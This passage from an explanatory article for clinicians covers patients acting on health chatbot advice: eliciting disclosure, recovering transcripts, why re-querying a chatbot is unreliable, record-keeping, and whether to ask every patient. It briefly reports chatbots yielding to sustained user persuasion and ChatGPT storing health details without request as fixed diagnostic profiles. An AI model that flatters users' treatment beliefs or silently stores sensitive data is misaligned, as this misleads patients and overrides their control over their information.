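Forms cost the least, but patients leave a lot off them. La Puma's *Dietary Supplement Use Underreported in the Office* summarises a 1999 study by Hensrud and colleagues of 200 people having a periodic health examination in Rochester, Minnesota. On a written medical questionnaire, 30.5% reported taking supplements, compared with 61% in a structured interview afterwards. Reported use of non-prescription medicines rose from 24.5% to 42.5%, which matters more because the medicine people took most often was aspirin.

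La Puma attributes the difference to a person asking instead of a form. That is probably part of it, since people skip items on a long form or can't remember how to spell a product. But the questionnaire covered the whole medical history, while the interviewer asked specifically about supplements and medicines, and the interview always came second. Some of the doubling may therefore come from the narrower focus and the second chance to answer, as with Ben-Arye and colleagues' patients. Most of what the interviews added was probably vitamins, as only two of the 122 supplement users were treating a disease.

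The interviewer in that study was not a physician, so the person asking need not be a doctor. The second most common reason the Polish respondents gave for silence was reluctance to undermine the physician's authority. This is a further reason to have someone else, such as a nurse, ask about chatbot advice, since patients have been using the chatbot to check the physician's judgement. No study has compared what patients tell doctors and nurses about chatbots, though. Nurses also need to ask specific questions. *Medication Reconciliation as Part of Admission Management*, a study in a hospital urology department, compared the nurses' routine medication history with a longer, structured one. Many patients mentioned supplements and non-prescription medicines only when asked specific questions with memorable examples. The longer history also took a great deal of time.

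Pharmacists are well placed to notice when a patient stops collecting a drug, and they can judge quickly whether a new herb is likely to interact with it. But hardly any of the American supplement users surveyed in 2007 had told a pharmacist about their supplements. A shop counter with a queue behind it is also a poor place to explain why one stopped an antidepressant. Pharmacists could more easily ask during a private medication review, or by telephone when a patient doesn't collect a prescription.

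Patients may be more open about embarrassing subjects on a form, because nobody is watching their face. In the Polish survey, far more people admitted on an anonymous online form to changing something because of AI without consulting a physician than had told a physician about using it. A clinic's form is not anonymous, so patients may be much less frank on it. Cami Winkelspecht, a psychologist in Delaware who works mainly with children and teenagers, told NPR that she is considering adding questions about AI to her intake form. On such a form, separate tick boxes for medicines, diet and missed care would probably work better than one blank line.

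The best approach may be to put the first three questions on the form and have a nurse or doctor go through them aloud, including any the patient answered no to. La Puma recommends asking in person about supplements even when the form already covers them. Whoever asks then has to tell the prescriber what the patient disclosed, since a disclosure that stays on the form or with the nurse doesn't protect the patient.

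### How the clinician reacts to the first answer

Patients often test a subject by mentioning something harmless first. A man who mentions that ChatGPT explained his cholesterol result will learn from his doctor's reply whether it is safe to say he has also halved his statin dose. Guzman and colleagues' interviews about supplements support this. Several patients said a provider's knowledge or openness gave them the confidence to speak, while others kept quiet because they expected prejudice. Guzman and colleagues suggest that a doctor can use one disclosure as an opening to ask about other products.

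How strongly a bad reaction affects later disclosure is much less certain. Nobody seems to have followed patients across visits to see whether those scorned for using a chatbot said less afterwards. Few of the studies on supplements found that an earlier bad experience kept patients silent, but they may have left out people who changed doctors or stopped going. Fear seems to affect disclosure more with chatbots than with supplements, so clinicians' reactions may matter more too.

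Saba told NPR that clients who feel judged will not want to work with their therapist. In the same report, Tom Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, said that people often tell chatbots what they can't tell others for fear of being judged, and suicidal thoughts may be among those things. If so, a doctor who laughs at a trivial question a patient asked ChatGPT may not hear about a serious one.

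Clinicians can be receptive without agreeing. The psychiatrist Darlene King describes in HCPLive (2026) patients who have told her, "ChatGPT has known me for 2 years, and it doesn't think I have schizophrenia". She goes back over the symptoms and earlier assessments with them, which answers the claim without giving them a reason to regret mentioning it. By contrast, a doctor threw the paper that one of the Turkish cancer patients had brought down in front of him, and that patient is unlikely to bring another.

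Sometimes the clinician has to object at once. A patient who has stopped an anticoagulant needs to hear that this is dangerous, and a neutral "that's interesting" would be a failure of care. The clinician can say so without mentioning the chatbot yet, and can ask why the patient wanted to stop. The patient often has a real complaint, such as bruising or tiredness, and may stop the drug again unless someone deals with it. General warnings about chatbots can wait until the end of the visit, because a patient who hears one first may not go on to say what he did.

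Even a good reception may not be enough to get patients to tell. Bowen Wan's doctor took seriously a request that ChatGPT had helped her write, though it is unclear whether the doctor knew ChatGPT had helped. Her parents allege that she later hid her taper from a doctor.

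## How can a clinician find out what the chatbot said?

Patients who say a chatbot led them to change a treatment can rarely repeat what it wrote, so the best evidence is the transcript. Without one, the clinician can look for traces such as pharmacy records and messages, or go through what the patient remembers. As a last resort, the clinician can put the patient's question to a chatbot again to see what it may have answered.

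### Why patients can't repeat the answer

People forget much of the medical information they hear, often within minutes. In the trial *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, patients who had just spoken to a physician at discharge recalled about 10 of the physician's 37 statements (27.8%). *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* summarises three studies from 1965 to 1976 in which patients did better, recalling 50% to 63% of their doctor's statements five minutes to two weeks later.

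The number of statements a doctor makes strongly affects how much patients remember. In the same summary, 81.8% of patients remembered everything when the doctor made two statements, but only 3.0% did when the doctor made seven or more. *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* studied patients with a single health problem and found that those given four instructions would almost certainly forget one or two. It did not confirm the often-quoted claim that patients immediately forget 40% to 80% of what medical staff tell them.

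All this research concerns advice from clinicians, mostly spoken. A chatbot's answer is usually in writing, and patients can reread it, which should help them remember it. But the answers are long. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, gave ChatGPT 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical consultation site. The answers averaged 377 words with GPT-5.3 and 451 with GPT-5.4. On average they brought up nearly seven diagnoses, tests, treatments or referrals that the patient had not mentioned. If patients forget written answers at all as they forget spoken ones, few could list everything in a reply that long a month later.

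The GPT-5.4 answers also named, on average, four of the five levels of care the researchers looked for, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Two people who read the same answer could therefore remember different advice, such as that it was fine to stay at home or that it might be an emergency.

A single reply may also mean little without the messages before it. "Yes, that sounds reasonable" could refer to a walk or to skipping insulin. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scripted a four-message conversation in which the user asks how effective a treatment is, mentions a friend's success and good reviews online, asks the chatbot to agree that it is safe, and thanks it for recommending the treatment. This sustained persuasion made the models' conclusions less consistent. The last message credits the chatbot with a recommendation whether or not it made one,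 and a real patient could easily do the same in the consulting room.

Patients usually paraphrase what the chatbot said. A patient who reports that "ChatGPT said I could halve it" might have read "doctors sometimes halve the dose", "ask your doctor about halving the dose" or "halve the dose". A paraphrase can easily leave out a condition attached to the advice, and that condition is often what made the advice safe.

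### The transcript

The quickest way to find out what the chatbot said is for the patient to open the conversation in the app. Whether it is still there depends on the product and how the patient used it.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Stays until the user deletes it | Google deletes it after 18 months by default | Stays in the history, and the user can delete it |
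| Deleted chat | Leaves the account at once, and OpenAI erases it within 30 days | Google aims to remove it from view at once | Leaves the history at once, and Anthropic erases it within 30 days |
| Private mode | Temporary chat: OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days | Temporary chat: Google keeps it for 72 hours | Incognito chat: Anthropic keeps it for 30 days |
| Download of all chats | Can take up to 7 days | Through Google Takeout | From the website or desktop app only |

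These rules come from the companies' own help pages, which they revise often. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that archiving a chat does not delete it, so a patient who can't see a conversation in the main list should check the archive and any second account. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lets users change the 18-month retention period to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Google also lists saved Gemini activity by day, which is useful when the clinician knows roughly when the treatment changed.

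A clinician cannot recover a chat that has been deleted. OpenAI states that neither the user nor its support staff can restore one. The company may keep a deleted chat beyond 30 days for legal or security reasons, and it has described a court order that affected how it keeps data during its dispute with The New York Times. A lawyer might one day obtain such a copy, but a clinician cannot get one during an appointment. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also allows for legal exceptions for Claude.

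Chats held in private modes can also be missing from a patient's history. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users can save a temporary chat as a regular one, but if they don't, they cannot reopen it from their history. Claude users cannot save an incognito chat to their history at all, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. Patients probably choose these modes for subjects that embarrass them, so the missing conversations may well be the ones they find hardest to describe.

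A copy of a deleted chat sometimes survives. Deleting a shared Gemini chat does not delete its public link, so a relative who received the link may still be able to open it. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation disables its link, but anyone who had already continued the conversation from that link keeps a copy in their own account. Files that the patient uploaded to ChatGPT, such as a photographed test result, can also remain after the chat is deleted.

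If the patient still has the conversation, he can show it on his phone, which is the simplest and most private method. Screenshots are almost as good and remain available if the conversation is later deleted, but the patient chooses what they show. A clinician should ask to see the patient's own message as well as the reply, and ask for the date.

Shared links are convenient but less private. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that anyone with a link from a personal account can open it, that links don't expire, and that users should not include health information in what they share. Google warns that people who receive a Gemini link can pass it on, and Privacy International's *Gemini* adds that a link could end up online, where search engines may index it. Shared chats can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* says that a shared Claude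 chat leaves out attached files, so a doctor may see an interpretation of blood results without the results.

Downloading a patient's full chat history makes sense only after serious harm, or when a long conversation matters and the clinician can wait. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a file with a viewer that lets the user search every conversation, though the download link from the settings menu expires after 24 hours. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* lists the same limit. Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* directs users to select their chats under "My Activity".

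Even a complete transcript may not show everything that shaped the answer, because ChatGPT can draw on earlier chats, saved details about the user or connected medical records. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a "Sources" list that can appear below a reply and show some of these sources. The list may be incomplete, and a shared link leaves it out, which is another reason to look at the conversation on the patient's own screen.

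### Traces the conversation leaves behind

If the transcript is gone, the chatbot's memory may still contain details from the conversation. OpenAI's saved memories are details about a user that are kept for later conversations. They are stored separately from chats, so deleting a chat does not automatically delete them. The patient can view them in the personalization settings.

ChatGPT's saved memories can show a clinician which health subjects a patient raised, but they are poor evidence of a diagnosis or of the advice given. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes an OpenAI policy against storing sensitive data such as health information unless the user asks. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which analysed 179,057 conversations by 1,057 ChatGPT users in four countries of the Global South, found that the system had stored over 95% of memories without an explicit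 request. It had also turned passing questions about symptoms into fixed diagnostic profiles, so a memory that reads "has a thyroid disorder" may record only that the patient once asked about one.

The health section of ChatGPT, available in the United States, may also contain clues. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* explains that users can keep a list of current medications there and update it in conversation, for example by writing that they no longer take a drug. The update doesn't change the clinic's records, so a drug that is on the clinic's list but missing from the patient's ChatGPT list is worth asking about.

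Most of the useful evidence is outside the chatbot. Pharmacy records show when a patient last collected a drug, and a tablet count shows roughly how many they have taken. Order confirmations give the product, strength and date of anything they bought online. For the man with bromism, an emailed confirmation could have identified the bromide while he was too ill to explain himself. Cancelled appointments and home blood pressure readings are also dated.

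These records show what the patient did, so the clinician doesn't have to rely on his memory, but none of them contains the chatbot's words. Messages to relatives come closest to a transcript, because people sometimes paste in the chatbot's answer or describe it within hours, when they remember it far better than they will at the next appointment.

### Taking the patient through it

The clinician can next ask for the patient's account, and the order of the questions affects how reliable it is. People are likely to remember what they did better than what they read, so the clinician can begin with what the patient changed and when. Asking whether the change came before or after a holiday or the last prescription helps to date it. The clinician can then ask about the old dose, the new dose, and whether the patient has kept to the new dose every day.

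The clinician can then ask what was bothering the patient when he opened the app and what he typed. What he left out may matter more. Like some of Bean and colleagues' participants, he may have omitted something important, such as his kidney disease or his other tablets. The clinician should also ask how he worded the question, because "Is this drug bad for me?" can get a different answer from "Is this drug right for me?"

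Only then should the clinician ask what the chatbot replied. An open question ("What do you remember of the answer?") should come before a specific one, since "Did it tell you to stop?" suggests an answer to the patient. He can then say which words he is sure of and which are the gist. It helps to ask whether the answer included advice to check with anyone first, and what he was supposed to do next. The next step in a plan is easy to overlook, and the clinician needs to know if the patient is partway through a taper.

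The patient's account can be wrong about how much the chatbot contributed. Following advice may feel less foolish than acting on one's own idea, so a patient may overstate the chatbot's role. Another may understate it to protect a tool he likes. Neither is necessarily lying, since after weeks of chatting it is hard to tell who first proposed what.

### Why asking again can't recover the answer

Re-querying the chatbot is the easiest check to misread, because the same question can produce a different reply. A language model builds its reply one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones. A different word early on can change the rest of the reply.

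Pu and colleagues measured how much ChatGPT's replies vary by asking it each of their 50 questions three times, in new chats with no memory or connected records. They compared replies using Jaccard overlap, the number of items two replies share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. For diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals, the overlap was 0.65 with GPT-5.3 and 0.59 with GPT-5.4, so two replies that each named nearly seven such items shared about five. The overlap was only 0.18 for the web pages that GPT-5.4 cited, so two replies with four or five links each had about one in common.

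A missing item may not matter much, but a reply's correctness can change too. Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 23 questions about adjusting diabetes drugs during the fast. They asked each question in English and Arabic on 1 March 2026 and again two weeks later. Compared with an international guideline, 77% of all the replies fully agreed, 12% partly agreed, and 11% contradicted it or gave harmful advice.

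The accuracy score was the same on both dates for 93 of the 138 pairs of replies (67.4%). With scores distributed as these were, two unrelated sets of replies would match about 62% of the time, so a good answer on one date was only a weak sign of a good answer to the same question on the other. Some of the change may come from the scoring, because each reply was scored only once, by someone who knew which chatbot had written it.

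Other studies found steadier answers. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, which concerns a little-understood condition of the penis, 14 of 16 answers kept the same accuracy rating four days later. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* found good reproducibility for doses in older people with reduced kidney function, although it also cites work by Morath and colleagues in which only 3 of 12 answers stayed the same over time. Even when the rating stays the same, the content of an answer can change. Two replies can both be rated accurate when only one mentions that doctors sometimes halve the dose, and the patient may have acted on that sentence.

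A chatbot may even answer a question on one occasion and refuse on another. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, researchers asked each question three times in the same words, and for some questions Gemini refused to answer once, twice or all three times. So a chatbot that refuses to answer in the clinic may still have answered the patient at home.

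The model may also have changed since the patient used it. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested chatbots on the same 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers were closer to the guidelines and others were further away. Companies also withdraw models. When Pu and colleagues returned to ChatGPT in August 2026, four months after their first round, they could no longer select GPT-5.4. GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT either, so nobody can use it there to check what it would have told Wan or Winters.

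Changing the wording of a question adds modestly to the variation in a chatbot's answers. Yun and colleagues gave eight models the same summaries of clinical trials and asked whether treatments worked. When they asked the same positive question twice, the two conclusions pointed the same way 76.2% of the time. When they asked one positive and one negative question ("Does it work?" and "Does it not work?"), agreement fell to 72.0%. Most of the disagreement therefore occurred even without a change in wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions outside medicine. Rewording a question without changing its meaning switched some answers between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. A doctor who reconstructs what the patient typed is also rewording the question.

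The hardest thing to recreate is the information the chatbot had about the patient. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit, evidently Winters's, in which ChatGPT allegedly adapted health answers to the user's religious identity, and note that nobody can reproduce such customization through the standard channels. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes test scenarios for a related danger, in which a chatbot treats an old change of medication as a rule to apply again. For example, if a patient's doctor once lowered a dose, the chatbot might suggest lowering it further. A new chat with no memory would be much less likely to suggest this.

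A clinician who repeats a patient's question may not reach the same version of the product. When Pu and colleagues selected ChatGPT's health feature for all 50 questions, it switched on for only 42. The other eight concerned someone else's health, which is how a doctor would naturally ask about a patient. Asking from the patient's own account would bring in the stored memory, but both the model and the memory may have changed since the patient asked.

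Asking the chatbot the same question again can show that a given answer is possible, as Eichenberger and colleagues did in the bromism case. Failing to reproduce the advice is much weaker evidence that the chatbot never gave it. If 11% of replies to a question are harmful, as in the Ramadan study, the chance that five replies in a row are all safe is 56% (0.89⁵). Getting that chance below 5% would take 26 replies, even if the wording, model and memory were identical to the patient's.

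OpenAI states that its consumer health feature is not for clinical use, so a doctor who repeats a patient's question there should protect the patient's privacy by leaving out names, dates of birth and any other identifying details.

### A worked example

In this invented case, a 58-year-old woman takes 100 micrograms a day of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, for an underactive thyroid. She sees her doctor on 10 November because she is tired. Her blood test shows high thyroid-stimulating hormone, which normally means she is getting too little levothyroxine. The doctor asks whether she has changed any dose, and she says she has been taking half a tablet since "some time in the autumn", after ChatGPT said her dose might be too high. She has deleted the chat because it also covered her marriage.

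| Step | What it recovers | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Nothing, since she deleted the chat and a download can't restore it | The full text |
| Chatbot memory | A saved note that thyroid tablets give her palpitations | What the chatbot advised |
| Tablet count and pharmacy record | The date she halved the dose | Why she halved it |
| Messages | A text to her sister on 30 September: "on half my thyroid pills now" | Whose idea it was |
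| Her own account | Palpitations began after she started a decongestant for a cold, which she did not mention to ChatGPT | Whether ChatGPT suggested halving or she did |
| Re-querying, three times | Two replies advise a blood test first, and one mentions that doctors may lower the dose | Which kind of reply she received |

The tablet count is the most useful evidence for dating the change. She started a supply of 56 tablets on 1 September and has six and a half left after her dose on the morning of 10 November, so she has used 49.5 tablets in 71 days. Half a tablet every day would have used 35.5. The other 14 tablets are the extra halves from 28 days when she took a whole one. She must therefore have switched from whole tablets to halves on 29 September, which fits the message to her sister. This assumes that she had no tablets left over from before and missed no doses, so the real date could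 be some days earlier or later.

The doctor can use that date to interpret the blood test. Thyroid-stimulating hormone takes about six weeks to settle after a change of dose, and six weeks have passed, so the high result reflects 50 micrograms a day and does not suggest that 100 was too little. Without the dose and date, the doctor might have raised the prescription to 125 micrograms. The woman could then have gone back to whole tablets, received too much, and had more palpitations. The decongestant can also cause palpitations, so it may explain why she wanted a lower dose.

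The deleted text would have shown whether ChatGPT told her to halve the tablets. That matters for a report to OpenAI and for how firmly the doctor warns her, but not for today's treatment. The text matters more when a patient is following a written schedule, because the clinician needs to see the remaining steps. It also matters more when the chatbot suggested a diagnosis, because its list of symptoms may show how much of the patient's description came from that list.

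### Reading someone's conversation

A chat about thyroid tablets may also contain questions about sex, money, drinking or a relative's illness. The clinician should ask before looking, explain why they need the transcript, and make clear that the patient can refuse and still get the same care. It is safer if the patient finds the passage and holds the phone, so that nobody scrolls into the rest. If a partner or parent is in the room, the patient may prefer to do this without them there. Before looking, the clinician should also say that they would need to act on any sign of immediate danger, such as a plan for suicide.

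A clinician can read a 450-word reply in about two minutes during a visit, but doesn't have time to go through a history as long as Wan's. The patient can search for the name of the drug and show the last exchange before he changed the dose. A clinician who needs more can ask for screenshots through the clinic's secure messaging system, though these may then become part of the record.

The medical record should give the drug, the old and new doses, the dates and the reason for the change, then the source of the advice and how the clinician knows about it. For the woman in the example, the note could read: "Halved levothyroxine to 50 micrograms about 29 September because of palpitations. Reports ChatGPT said dose might be too high. Chat deleted, not seen." The last sentence makes clear that the note relies on her memory of the chat. If the clinician has seen the chat, quoting one sentence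 is usually enough. Copying in the whole conversation would expose private matters to everyone with access to the record and make the dose harder to find.

After serious harm, the patient should save the conversation the same day. Deleted chats cannot be recovered, and Google could automatically delete an older Gemini chat before anyone asks for it.

### Correcting the advice and reporting harm

The clinician should tell the woman in the example that whole tablets are right for her and that the decongestant may have caused the palpitations. The clinician should also acknowledge anything the chatbot got right. Too much levothyroxine does cause palpitations, and denying this would give her a reason to trust ChatGPT over her doctor.

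The correction should be short, because patients retain little of a long explanation. The clinician can write the dose down and ask the patient to explain the plan in his own words. If he describes it wrongly, the clinician can correct him before he goes home. Asking "Do you understand?" is less useful because patients nearly always say yes.

The chatbot's memory may need correcting too. If it still includes "takes 50 micrograms", later answers may use the wrong dose. OpenAI lets users correct or delete saved memories, and any medication list in ChatGPT's health section would also need updating.

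Companies accept reports about harmful answers. OpenAI offers a reporting option on some shared conversations and a general form for reporting content. Google accepts feedback within Gemini and has people review it. If the user has turned off saved activity, the feedback also includes the last 24 hours of chats. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, and Anthropic keeps feedback on Claude for five years. The patient should know this before deciding whether to send feedback, and the decision should be the patient's.

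Reporting the event to the company does not inform other clinicians. A hospital or practice can record it in its own incident system, where colleagues may notice a second case. Clinicians and patients can also report harm from medicines and medical devices through the Food and Drug Administration's MedWatch programme in the United States or the Yellow Card scheme in the United Kingdom. General-purpose chatbots do not fit easily into either scheme, because OpenAI and Google say theirs are not intended for medical use. A report needs to include the product's name, the date, the patient's message, the reply and what the patient then did. If the reply comes from asking the chatbot again, the person reporting it needs to note that.

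## Should every patient be asked at every visit?

Working out what a chatbot told a patient can take up much of an appointment, so a clinician will do it only when the patient's answers give a reason to. Asking every patient an opening question takes perhaps half a minute each time, but a clinic would do so thousands of times a year. Professional bodies have given little advice on whether this is worth the time.

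### Who recommends asking

No professional body seems to recommend that doctors ask every patient about chatbots at every visit. The closest recommendation comes from mental health care. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) urges clinicians to "proactively ask patients about their use" of chatbots and wellness apps, and to check in regularly about any guidance patients get from them. It also advises clinicians to screen vulnerable patients, such as people with delusions or people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who repeatedly seek reassurance from a chatbot.

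The advisory covers patients in therapy, but not those who come in for something like a sore knee. Its panel of 15 experts cited dozens of studies about chatbots and apps, but none in support of the recommendation to ask. Vaile Wright of the association told Michigan Public that Saba and Weeks's proposal was "very aligned" with the advisory.

In *Bot Talk*, Pierce (2026) reports that the Texas psychiatrist Thomas Kim recommends physicians ask about AI just as they ask about neglect, abuse or access to firearms. Kim advises two committees of the Texas Medical Association, which published the article in its magazine, but the comparison is his own. The association's new policy addresses a different issue, opposing AI as an independent tool for diagnosing or prescribing.

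The American Medical Association's patient handout, *AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), offers sample prompts, including one for generating questions to ask the doctor, and warns against relying on AI in emergencies or for treatment decisions. It does not suggest that patients tell their doctor what the chatbot answered, or that doctors ask about it.

The broadest advice outside the United States comes from Avant, a medical defence organisation representing over half of Australia's doctors. Baird, in *When AI enters your practice*, recommends asking patients early in the consultation whether they have already used an AI tool or online resource, and calls this "simply good history-taking". But he gives this advice while discussing patients who arrive confident of an AI diagnosis, and he is partly trying to protect doctors from legal claims. InSight+ (2026), an Australian medical news magazine,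 quotes a clinician who already tries to ask routinely whether patients have been to "Dr Google or Dr ChatGPT". The RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, gives family doctors more passive advice, which is to expect more far-reaching conversations about ChatGPT Health and be prepared for patients who bring its answers.

Others want clinicians to ask only some patients. The Medical Republic's *Beware of patient AI misuse* reports that Dr Penney urged GPs to consider screening some patients, particularly the younger and more tech-savvy. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* describes a proposal that clinicians assessing someone with a disturbed mental state start with a gentle question, then ask about dependence if the answer warrants it.

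Psychiatrists who favour asking disagree about how much to ask. Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *The Parallel Consultation*, reviewed 32 publications and concluded that psychiatry should screen for AI use routinely and return to the subject at later visits. They acknowledge that their recommendation rests on expert opinion, since nobody has shown that it improves psychiatric outcomes. Hudon and colleagues also favour routine questions, but they would let the patient's problem and the time available determine how detailed the questions are, and they do not intend their framework as a screening tool.

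Mario Elia, a family physician in London, Ontario, doesn't think doctors need to ask every patient. He prefers to ask broadly whether the patient has come across anything that worried them (Smith, 2026, *Patients are using AI for health information*, Ontario Medical Association).

### The case for asking everyone

Many patients who follow chatbot advice won't raise it themselves. In the surveys of chatbot users, the share who had told a clinician ranged from about an eighth in Poland to about two thirds among American research volunteers.

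Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% of more than 1,200 American psychologists surveyed had patients who used it. This doesn't show that patients are more open than this section suggests, because a psychologist who has heard about AI use from one patient can say yes. If each psychologist had 40 patients, and each patient had a 3.6% chance of having mentioned AI, 77% of psychologists would have heard about it from at least one of them (1 − 0.964⁴⁰), even though about 96% of patients had not mentioned it.

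Some of the silent patients do see doctors, who therefore have a chance to ask. Kahlon and colleagues cite McBain and colleagues' survey of young Americans, in which those who used chatbots for mental health advice had nearly twice the odds of having discussed their mental health with a physician in the previous six months (odds ratio 1.89, 95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03).

Asking everyone also spares patients from wondering why the doctor picked them. If doctors ask only patients who seem anxious or confused, those patients learn that they come across that way. In a survey by Wójcik and colleagues, most of the Polish respondents wanted physicians to ask.

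Clinicians who asked only the patients they thought likely to use chatbots for health advice would probably miss many users. By Pew's figures, a practice with 100 patients under 30 and 300 aged 65 or over would have about 44 users in the younger group and 51 in the older one. Ayo-Ajibola and colleagues found that ChatGPT health users in their sample tended to have less education and poorer health than non-users, and to get care from places such as urgent care centres and emergency departments. A doctor looking for young, tech-savvy patients would overlook many of these people. Nobody seems to have tested how well clinicians guess which patients are users, so the argument rests on surveys of patients.

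### Objections, and how well they stand up

The most obvious problem is time. According to TechTarget's *How health systems can navigate the rise of the consumer AI chatbot*, most clinicians have only 15 or 20 minutes with a patient, and there is no great solution to that yet. A question that takes half a minute would use about 3% of such a visit, and more if the patient says yes. Nicole Lamoureaux, who heads an American association of free clinics, argues in the same article that clinicians need to ask anyway. Having a nurse ask, or putting the question on a form, would save some of the doctor's time.

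The half minute also has to be taken from something else in the visit. Trials have shown that brief advice from a doctor helps some smokers quit, but no trial has shown that asking about chatbots helps anyone. Clinicians can reply that the most useful question, whether the patient has started, stopped or changed any treatment, already belongs in a medicines history. That is a good reason to ask it, but not to add a separate question about AI, which would have to compete for time with the question about smoking.

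Elia objects that a doctor can learn what matters without mentioning AI. Many doctors already ask something like his question, so it adds no work, and it suits patients who arrive worried about a particular diagnosis. But the question is about worries, and a woman whom a chatbot has reassured about halving her tablets has none to report, though she is the patient the doctor most needs to hear from. Gama and colleagues also found that students reported less about their medicines when asked open questions than when asked specific ones.

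A written answer can expose private matters to anyone who can open the medical record. A sample note by Hudon and colleagues records that the patient uses a chatbot for emotional support one to two hours a day, feels understood by it, and denies having used it for help with suicidal thoughts. A psychiatrist may need that much detail, but a dermatologist's patient would have good reason to object to it. Doctors can limit this exposure by recording only the treatment change and its source. Asking may also help protect privacy by opening a discussion of what is unsafe to share with a chatbot, which the American Psychological Association wants clinicians to have with patients.

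Recording the answer could also expose the clinician to legal claims. A doctor whose notes mention a stopped anticoagulant and who did nothing is much harder to defend than one who never asked, even if not asking was careless. Organisations that deal with such claims, however, emphasise the danger of not recording it. Baird advises doctors to record that the patient brought an AI opinion, what it said and how they responded, because this protects them if the clinical picture later changes. *When Patients Bring AI into the Exam Room*, from the American malpractice insurer COPIC, gives similar advice and adds that doctors should avoid phrases such as "patient insists".

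Both organisations' advice is useful because they know how complaints begin, but neither publishes figures on claims involving chatbots. They also mostly discuss patients who bring an AI diagnosis or ask for a test, and the doctor can answer those patients in person. A form that nobody reads is riskier, because if a patient ticks "stopped a medicine" on a waiting-room tablet and then has a stroke, the clinic has written proof that it was told. A clinic should therefore ask the question only if somebody will read the answer before the patient leaves.

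As chatbot use spreads, asking patients whether they use chatbots will also become less informative. If 95% of patients use one for health, a doctor learns almost nothing from a yes and must still ask nearly everyone what they did. The number of patients who have followed chatbot advice would probably rise too, so asking directly about that would become more useful.

Other people stay away from doctors, as the pastor Scott Winters did, and never hear the question. Health Tech World's *‘Highly concerning’ poll reveals one in seven preferring AI* describes a British poll in which about a fifth of chatbot users had decided against seeking a consultation because of something the chatbot told them. In KFF's poll, as reported by Patient Care Online (2026), about one in five cited the lack of an appointment or of a usual provider, and a similar share cited the cost of care. Such people are probably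 less common in clinics than in surveys of the public, so a clinic that relies on national figures will overestimate how many of its patients use chatbots. Asking therefore achieves less than those figures suggest, but it is still worth asking the patients who do come.

### How many useful answers?

The yield of asking 1,000 patients is a product of five shares:

yield = 1000 × u × a × (1 − d) × s × m

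Here u is the share of patients who have used a chatbot about their health since the last visit, a is the share of those users who followed its advice, and d is the share of those followers who would have told the clinician without being asked. Among the other followers, s is the share who tell when asked, and m is the share of their disclosures that lead the clinician to change something.

All five values are assumptions. A cautious set is u = 0.15, a = 0.4, d = 0.3, s = 0.47 and m = 0.1. Out of 1,000 patients, 150 have used a chatbot, 60 of them have followed its advice, and 42 of those would not have mentioned it. About 20 of the 42 mention it when asked, and the clinician changes care for 2. At 30 seconds each, asking all 1,000 patients takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. That is a little over four hours, or the length of 13 to 17 appointments, for each patient whose care changes.

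With u = 0.3 and m = 0.3 and the other values unchanged, the yield is about 12, and each useful answer takes about 42 minutes. A u of 0.3 is close to KFF's 32% for the past year. The lower u suits a clinic with many older patients, and it also allows for the time since the last visit, which is often less than a year.

The table shows how far each input could move the cautious result of 2 if the others stayed as they were.

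| Input | Cautious value | Possible range | Yield over that range | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot (u) | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.44 | 1.3 to 5.8 | Pew: 17% of those aged 65 and over, 44% of those under 30 |
| Followed advice (a) | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.0 to 3.0 | Yun and Bickmore: about 48%, from 63 users |
| Would have told anyway (d) | 0.3 | 0.12 to 0.68 | 2.5 to 0.9 | Polish survey: 12%; American volunteers: about 68% |
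| Tells when asked (s) | 0.47 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 3.8 | Ben-Arye and colleagues, on supplements: 46.8% |
| Care changes (m) | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 9.9 | None |

The last input, m, adds the most uncertainty to the yield because nobody has measured it. Doubling m, u, a or s doubles the yield, but the evidence limits the plausible range of u, a and s more. In a survey included in Smith's article, 97% of Canadian physicians said they had intervened to prevent or deal with harm after a patient followed false health information online, including from AI. So m is above zero, but the survey doesn't show by how much, because a physician could give that answer after one case in a whole career and the question covered everything on the internet.

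The value for a is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on what counts as following advice. In Ayo-Ajibola and colleagues' survey, 31% of ChatGPT health users had medicated themselves or changed a medication because of what they read, 20% had refused tests or medicines, and 15% had cancelled an appointment. Counting only these actions, which are serious enough to interest a clinician, would lower a and raise m, while a broader definition would do the reverse.

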